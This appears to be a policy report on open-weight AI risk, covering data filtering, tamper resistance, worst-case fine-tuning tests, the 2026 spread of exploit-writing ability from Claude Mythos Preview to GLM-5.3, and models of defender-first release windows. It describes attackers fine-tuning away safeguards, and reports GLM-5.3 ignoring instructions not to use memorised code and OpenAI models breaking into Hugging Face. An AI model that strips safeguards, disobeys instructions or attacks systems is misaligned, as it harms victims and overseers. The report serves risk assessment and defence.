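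The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of specialist text, far more than the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't bring back the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the main rival defence. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model don't want to make it dangerous.

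Ten thousand training steps is still not many, and an attacker who can run a hundred can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be harder. The dataset and test they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the team gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. A defence added after training helped with this, but nothing the team tried withstood the abstract and harmful fine-tuning together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could also read it, so the model may add little. But experts are better than beginners at finding and using the right papers, and the same may be true of models, though nobody seems to have tested this on large ones.

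The results may not carry over to leading models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the study, and larger models can learn more from each document, so a few documents that slip through the filter might be enough to teach it the hazardous material. Filtering was also less effective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as a similar closed model whose biology data hadn't been cut this way. A model may learn most of what a large dataset contains from half of it. Removing nearly everything on a subject seems to work much better than removing only part of it.

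Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. It can remove specialised facts, but a model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which were trained on data with the toxic text removed, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt. Hacking may be the most difficult case, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as protecting it. A developer that filtered out that knowledge might end up with a model that is worse at programming.

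### Training models to resist changes

Developers can also try to add protections after a model has been trained on dangerous material. Unlearning trains the model to respond as if it had never been trained on a subject. Another method disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the subject comes up. Both take much less compute than training a new model on filtered data.

But so far these methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it, so a little further training can bring it back. The versions that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because the fake documents made them more familiar with the subject.

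A developer could also train a model so that its dangerous skills sit in a separate part of the network, then leave that part out of the published file. For hacking skills, this could work better than filtering, because the developer could keep the full version for trusted users. Researchers have shown the method only at small scale.

### Testing the worst version before release

If people can change a published model, testing it only as released can badly understate the risk. A model that refuses every question about weapons gets a perfect score on a refusal test, but that test doesn't measure what the model could do if someone removed the refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts this point and says testing should cover the ways an attacker could realistically modify the model.

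Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did this for the larger gpt-oss model. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they removed the model's refusals and used OpenAI's own training methods to make separate versions as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

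The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. On OpenAI's biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. The model already attempted the hacking tests without refusing, so removing its refusals didn't help. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach High in either area, and the company published the weights.

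This was a serious test, and much better than counting refusals. It could still have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could be, because the team had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. On the other hand, the team didn't give rival open models the same harmful training, so gpt-oss may have looked more dangerous relative to them than it really was.

A bigger problem is that the result goes out of date while the weights stay public. Attackers in 2027 will have better tools and training methods than OpenAI had in August 2025, and they can apply them to the same weights. Wallace and colleagues also warned about a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last. Every developer could truthfully say its own model added little, even if the releases together took open models past a dangerous level.

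Few developers have published tests like these. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for popular 2025 models from the ten open-weight developers with the most downloads. Six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, sometimes in a single sentence. Only OpenAI reported testing harmful modifications. None described a staged release, a way to trace derivatives or training to resist tampering. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't report, and practice has changed a little since. For example, Z.ai gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

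### Who is responsible for a modified model?

A closed developer is clearly responsible for its model's safeguards, but for an open model at least four groups share the work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out duties for each group. The framework is a joint project of Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

| Group | What it can do | What it can't do |
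|---|---|---|
| Developer | Filter data, test modified versions, choose who gets access first | See or change copies that people have downloaded |
| Modifier | Test the model again after changing it, and pass on warnings and restrictions | Control the next person's changes |
| Host | Remove harmful versions, check who users are, monitor models on its own servers | Reach people who run the model privately |
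| User or business | Add filters and report problems | Judge how safe the model is without good documentation |

The most common gap in risk management probably involves people who mean no harm. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on its customer service records and publishes the result. The developer tested only the original, the company checked whether the new model answers customers well, and the download site didn't test it. They all behaved reasonably, but nobody checked whether the safeguards still worked.

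Licence restrictions also get lost because people who upload derivatives don't reliably copy the terms. Hugging Face would have to check thousands of new models a day to catch every one that breaks its rules. Removing a harmful model may also come too late to stop it spreading. The *Artifacts Hub*, a tracker run by the open-model newsletter Interconnects, recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 within weeks of Z.ai publishing its weights.

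Someone who deliberately uses a modified model to commit a crime is responsible for it. It is much less clear whether the person who removed the safeguards, or the developer who knew somebody would remove them, shares the blame. Tse and colleagues leave this as "an open question".

Better tracing would at least show which model a derivative came from. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method that compares the weights of related models to work out which is the parent and which is the child. On compressed models from three families, it found all three original models and got the direction of all 37 parent-child links right. It also usually traced merged models to the family's original, but couldn't identify which models had been merged. A method like this could help a host find every derivative of a model with a known fault, but it can't examine files on private computers or show who is using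 a model and for what.

### What good practice would require

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in training data, resistance to tampering, testing, staged release and tracing. They ask, for example, how to filter data in hundreds of languages, which attacks a worst-case test should include, and how to trace a model derived from several others. The field is so immature that even a developer that wanted to do everything right would have no standard test for whether its safeguards will last.

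To make decisions anyway, Tse and colleagues propose that developers consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what the most capable modified version could do, and how well society could cope with the harm. The first three add to the risk and the fourth offsets it. A model that is unsafe to publish today could therefore become safe once most companies have fixed the software flaws it can find.

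The result puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up, but only if the risk would be acceptable even for a version without safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer should limit or stage access, for example by letting researchers and auditors in first. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only hosts, defenders and other outsiders can still do much about it.

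Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. An open model becomes available to everyone at once, and one skilled team can remove its safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't do so themselves. This reasoning is sound, and, notably, a leading open-weight company has endorsed it.

The framework is less convincing on models well below the closed frontier. It recommends only light checks before their release, on the grounds that they add little to what closed models already offer. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and the frontier is moving fast. A model far behind the frontier in 2027 could be more capable than one that closed developers withheld from the public in 2026. The framework tells developers to review the cumulative effect of many releases, but it doesn't say at what point they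 should stop.

It is also voluntary, and developers decide which zone their own models belong in. *Beyond the Binary*, which proposes a similar system of tiers, points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Attackers need only one such model, so the protection from careful developers depends on the least careful developer with comparable abilities.

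## What happened when strong hacking ability reached both tracks in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release to the public, and gave it to selected defenders instead. About four and a half months later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which wrote working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's comparison. Some large companies used the time in between to fix hundreds of flaws in their software. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, struggled more, and by November they had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

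### April: Mythos Preview goes to defenders

Attackers look for flaws in a program so they can write exploits for them, and defenders look for the same flaws so they can fix them. A model that is good at finding flaws helps both sides, so it matters which side gets it first.

Anthropic announced its plan on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, and more than 40 other organisations would get access too. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

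The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

Mythos Preview's lead over other models depends on the skill. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common view that it was better than other models at finding flaws in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Its lead in writing exploits is better documented. Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend on a set of benchmarks that mostly measure exploit writing. One of the hardest tests is ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages.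 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview got its own code to run on the target for 21 of the flaws. No other model did this for any flaw in the standard set-up.

### May: finding outpaces fixing

The first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic systems, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

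Firefox is the clearest success. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to better models and partly to the team's improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

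Progress was much slower in open-source projects. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of them and reported 530 serious flaws, of which the maintainers had fixed 75. Some of the other reports were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced fixes. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

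Outsiders couldn't check much of this. Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The security company VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic's public list had stayed at 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks, although the company claimed 88 published advisories. Anthropic had a good reason to hold back details, since describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that will let people check later that nobody has changed the record, but outsiders still can't judge how serious the hidden flaws are.

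### June and July: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after a US government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't prevent it from helping to write exploits, but its hacking ability was about level with Claude Opus 4.6's and still well short of Mythos Preview's.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that, within days, criminal hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to use GLM-5.2.

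Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before anyone could download the model, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on ExploitBench and on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had earlier given to GLM-5.2.

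On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but never reached the last stage, in which the attacker's own code runs on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best closed models reached between steps 28 and 29.

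But K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. An attacker who can make many attempts may care more about the one success than about the average. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the target, so a real company with reasonable security would be much harder to attack.

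### August: GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company claimed the model was close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The table gives scores from Z.ai's own comparison, as listed in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm they are real.

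| Model | Finding flaws (CyberGym) | Writing exploits (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. In a timed test of exploit writing, it completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai ran its evaluations with Anthropic's Claude Code software and turned web tools off, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

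GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came entirely from further training of the same base model. Z.ai gave it longer and more varied practice tasks, including ones that rewarded it for finding security flaws, and its ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking in 2025, extra training barely helped. GLM-5.3's gains suggest that this result doesn't hold for larger and newer models, and that a well-funded attacker might be able to train published weights well beyond their original ability, though few attackers have Z.ai's staff or computers.

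Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

The testers included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reported that the testers had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

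Maintainers need about two weeks to fix one serious flaw, by Anthropic's figures, so Z.ai's two-week delay was too short to fix many of them. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users but, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* noted, it admitted that it couldn't control downloaded copies. The delay gave Z.ai time to test the model and partners time to start work. It also set a useful precedent for other Chinese developers, but it probably did little to reduce what attackers could do in September.

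OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August, before the weights were released. He warned that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", a warning his company had an interest in making.

### September and October: outsiders test GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. On 29 September, Anthropic published a direct comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

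Those are success rates of about 12% and 14%. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would often differ by that much through luck, so the test can't show that Mythos Preview was better. It also can't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the frontier, because by then Mythos Preview was almost six months old and Anthropic had stronger models.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that the model's release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they accepted that it would also help defenders. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since Z.ai sells a much cheaper rival and a warning about open models is also an argument for buying closed ones. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

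The finding by CAISI, which doesn't sell models, supports Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 was a real advance for open models. CAISI is a US government body and so isn't neutral about Chinese technology, but Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a similar result. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that the institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits. Tests by Anthropic and by Irregular, an AI security research firm, showed that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

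Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In one, it broke into an application and used that access to reach other services inside the network. Closed models had started to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

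Irregular also found a problem with tests of flaw-finding. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the program's code. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when explicitly told not to. Closed models also do this, so it doesn't explain why GLM-5.3 scored high on CyberGym compared with them. But turning off web access doesn't stop models from using remembered code, and all these models may do worse on a company's private code than on famous public programs.

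### Turning fixes into attacks

On 29 October Epoch AI published a study of what attackers can learn from a security fix. The code of an open-source program like Firefox is public, so developers often publish a fix before they send it to users as an update. Anyone who reads the fix can see which part of the program was faulty. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

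Anthropic had found something similar with Mythos Preview. The model produced eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. It also produced eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Working backwards from a fix to an attack used to need rare expertise, which gave users some time to install updates. Epoch's result is more worrying because it came from a model that anyone can download.

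Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. That helps less if a model can work out the flaw from the changed code alone. A browser maker can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix's code and shipping the update, which most home users will get automatically. A hospital or factory that tests every update for weeks before installing it is more exposed, because attackers may now be able to use each fix it hasn't installed to work out how to attack it.

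This also complicates the benefits of Project Glasswing. By May, the security company Palo Alto Networks was putting more than five times as many fixes as usual into a release. These fixes made the customers who installed them safer, but may have made other customers easier to attack, at least by anyone who had not already found the flaws. In its May update, Anthropic therefore recommended protections that don't depend on any single fix arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full records of network activity.

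### What defenders did with the head start

The head start lasted from 7 April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. Some partners had several more weeks, because they had used Mythos Preview before the announcement.

Four and a half months is roughly how long the software industry normally allows for fixing a flaw and installing the fix. By convention, people who find a flaw give the maintainer 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. If the maintainer fixes it sooner, the finders wait about 45 days after the fix so that users can install it. For a flaw found on 7 April and fixed just before the deadline, the details would have stayed private until about 20 August. A maintainer who learned of a flaw in mid-June would still have been within the 90 days when GLM-5.3 came out.

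Anthropic's public dashboard shows how far open-source projects got. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The November figures also include flaws that Anthropic's other Claude models found.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
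| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of open flaws tripled, even though the share patched doubled. The November count includes the two months after GLM-5.3's release, so maintainers had presumably fixed fewer than 629 flaws when attackers got the weights.

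These figures probably make maintainers look slower than they were. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers also decide not to fix some real bugs, such as those an attacker could rarely reach. But the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

Maintainers were one bottleneck, and checking and reporting flaws was another. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. About 94% of the flaws they checked were real. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report.

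Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security in the spring, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did this with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview, so early access to the best model may matter less than having paid staff who know the code and are allowed to change it. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson, as its plan for expanding Glasswing said it would shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

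### Z.ai's case for open tools

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams need strong tools as much as large companies do, and that a few closed providers shouldn't decide who gets them. When it announced GLM-5.3, it wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces." Its "Open Source Shield" programme offers to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to a model for defensive work. Wagner described the plan as a kind of Project Glasswing that treats openness as an advantage.

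The best evidence for this argument comes from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. The safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping Hugging Face investigate the attack, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. A closed model's safeguards can't always distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one, and a company under attack can't wait for a provider to approve its application.

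Closed developers can reduce this problem by approving more defenders in advance. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access, each including its most capable models with fewer restrictions. That was more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and foreign defenders still need an American company's approval. A small team that can afford the hardware can run its own copy of GLM-5.3 without waiting for an American company or needing its approval.

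The argument works best for teams that can fix what they find. A start-up that runs GLM-5.3 on its own code can patch the flaws it finds the same afternoon. Volunteer projects could get even more reports that nobody has time to read as more people use better scanners. Z.ai could also have helped many small teams through hosted access alone, without giving attackers the weights, though the teams would have had less privacy and control.

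### Have attackers used open models?

There is little public evidence of serious attacks using these models. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert's observation that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

The most specific report came in August, when researchers at the company Dream said that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is software that directs a model through a task, and it can be open-source even if the model isn't, so the report doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight model. The attack also happened before GLM-5.3's weights were available.

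In June, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had seen in real use weren't very good. He thought most criminals who wanted to use AI on a large scale still lacked the skill. GLM-5.3 writes much better exploits than the models available then, so his judgement may already be out of date.

Attacks with a private copy are also hard to trace, because a victim usually sees only what the attacker did and can't tell which model, if any, wrote the code. Investigations often take months. Still, if GLM-5.3 had caused a large wave of successful attacks in its first weeks, security companies would probably have noticed the increase even without knowing the cause. The lack of reports is decent evidence against an immediate disaster. It is much weaker evidence against quiet use by a skilled group, or against attacks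 on organisations that don't install this autumn's fixes.

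## Does holding a model back make people safer?

Withholding a model protects people only from attackers who can't get something similar elsewhere, and it keeps the model from people who would use it for defence. Giving chosen defenders a model a few months early probably helps against hacking, as long as they can fix flaws quickly. The case for withholding is stronger for biological weapons, because nobody can quickly repair the weaknesses that a new disease would exploit.

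### Marginal risk

A chatbot that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is in an encyclopedia. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open models. An analyst describes the attack and the likely attackers, then works out how much of this harm already happens and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of what harm open models add, assesses how easily new defences could offset it, and states the remaining uncertainties.

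Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, from scams to bioweapons, and found that six had skipped or only partly covered some of these steps. The studies weren't necessarily wrong, but they didn't show that open models had made the world more dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk differed by type of misuse. It was considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Someone could fine-tune an open image model to imitate a particular person, and people without any skill could then use the fine-tuned model. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because hackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

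That judgement about hacking dates from February 2024 and no longer holds. GLM-5.3 can turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack for about $1,000, which no freely available tool could do in 2024.

### Choosing what to compare with

The size of a model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines, a world without modern AI and the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers often don't make clear which one they are using.

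Developers that compare each model only with the last one can miss how small increases in risk add up, a problem Wallace and colleagues raised about open releases. Ten releases that each raise the risk of some disaster by 5% together raise it by 63% (1.05^10 = 1.63). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that this could happen without anyone noticing. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommended deciding on a tolerable level of total risk before measuring what each release adds.

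Percentage increases can mislead too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, so developers should report the absolute increase in harm.

Companies can also use comparisons with rivals as an excuse to be less careful. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some safety frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that attackers would use the competitor's model instead. But a company can easily misjudge a rival's model, and some harms grow with the number of users, whatever the rival does. For example, if two popular chatbots give bad medical advice, more people get hurt than if only one does.

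Open-weight developers have a better reason than closed developers to compare their models with those already available, because they can't step in after release. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Comparing a model with its substitutes on release day doesn't account for substitutes that arrive later. If attackers have no substitute today but will have one in five months, withholding the model protects people for about five months. How much that delay helps depends on what defenders can do in that time.

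### Four policies and three groups

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In it, a developer has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and the developer can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Who gets the model |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Approved users, through the developer's servers |
| Defender-first window | Chosen defenders now, and everyone later |
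| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone now, with safeguards that skilled users can remove |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone now, with few safeguards |

Sophisticated attackers, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, have other ways to get a comparable model. They might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers have few of these options and mostly use whatever is public. Defenders include thousands of software maintainers and organisations, many of them short of money and staff.

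In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a random time. The rate is λ_S for sophisticated attackers and λ_D for defenders. Commey assumes these rates are constant, so a group that has searched for a year is no more likely to succeed this week than one that started yesterday. To have no substitute after *t* years, a group must fail in every short interval up to then. Multiplying those chances together gives:

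chance of still having no substitute = e^(−λt)

The average wait is 1/λ years, where λ is the yearly rate. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. With these numbers, withholding a model delays defenders about four months longer than sophisticated attackers.

### What release adds for each group

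Suppose the model gives one unit of capability to anyone who can use it. If the developer publishes the weights today, every group has the full unit a year from now. If the developer withholds them, sophisticated attackers still have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within the year. Release therefore gives these attackers 0.39 of a unit more, on average, than withholding would.

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability added by release |
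|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Nearly 1 |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers here because defenders are slower to find substitutes. If defenders were faster, release would help the attackers more. In Commey's example, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, so release adds 0.82 of a unit to attackers and only 0.22 to defenders.

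The table also assumes that the model is equally useful for attack and defence. In Commey's main example, the model is slightly more useful to attackers, at 1.10 units compared with 0.95. Defenders still gain more over a year, by 0.47 to 0.43. But over any period shorter than about seven months, sophisticated attackers gain more, because few of them would have found a substitute by then. These figures count only direct use, while Commey also credits defenders for helping one another. The same numbers can therefore support release for someone planning a year ahead and a delay for someone worried about the next three months.

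### Can chosen defenders act in time?

A defender-first window, which gives defenders early access to a model, succeeds only if they have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years. Their chance of success is then the product of two simpler chances.

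One is the chance that something happens before the window closes, either because defenders finish or because attackers find a substitute. The two rates add together, so this chance is 1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ). The other is the chance that the defenders were the ones who got there first, which is their share of the combined rate, μ/(μ+λ_S). Multiplying them gives:

chance of success = μ/(μ+λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ))

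If the window is six months and defenders need six months on average, μ is 2. With λ_S at 0.95, the defenders' share is 2/2.95, or 0.68. The chance that something happens within six months is 0.77, so the chance of success is 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52%.

The last column of the next table is based on the assumption that attackers find a substitute in five months on average, which is about how far open models trailed closed ones at hacking in December.

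| Defenders' average time | Success if attackers average 13 months | Success if attackers average 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 84% | 70% |
| 6 months | 52% | 40% |
| 2 years | 18% | 13% |

Well-staffed software companies are probably near the top row. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about 63 days for the software industry to fix a known flaw. Volunteer projects may be closer to the bottom row. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, and those reports were about four months old on average. At a constant rate, the wait for a patch would be over two years, or less if many of the reports were false alarms.

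Speeding up the defenders helps more than giving them more time. In the 52% case, doubling the window to a year raises the chance of success to 64%, while halving the defenders' average time to three months raises it to 74%. A developer planning another window like Project Glasswing might therefore do more good by paying people to write and test fixes than by waiting a few more months. Commey recommends ending a window when milestones are met, such as tested patches, rather than on a set date.

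### A second model of early access

Landolt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by modelling a contest in which each side takes one step a week. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the published fix.

Because the attacker's route is shorter, giving both sides a better model doesn't help defenders much. When both moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders' losses barely changed. When only defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had the older Claude Opus 4.6, attacks fell by about a quarter and losses by 28%. Withholding the new model from everyone also worked less well than a period when only defenders had it, because defenders lost its help.

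The best window for Mythos Preview lasted 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two. These lengths are much less reliable than the general finding, because Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay from a range in which some window would be best, and estimated each model's abilities by asking a panel of AI-simulated experts. They also assumed that attackers can't get a comparable model during the window, whereas Commey's formula includes that risk.

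### Testing Commey's assumptions

Commey's formula may make windows look less useful than they are, because it assumes that attackers find a substitute at a constant rate. If they average five months, that assumption gives them an 18% chance of finding one in the first month. But the best substitute may be an open-weight model that attackers can't get until its developer publishes it. If they got their substitute exactly five months into a six-month window, defenders who average six months would succeed 57% of the time rather than 40%, and those who average two months would succeed 92% of the time rather than 70%.

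An open release also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey assumes the two groups search for substitutes independently, which rules out shared events like this. If most substitutes come from open releases, defenders don't wait much longer than attackers, and it is harder to argue that withholding a model hurts defenders most.

Theft is different because a spy agency that steals a model won't share it with hospitals. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights, but they warned that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

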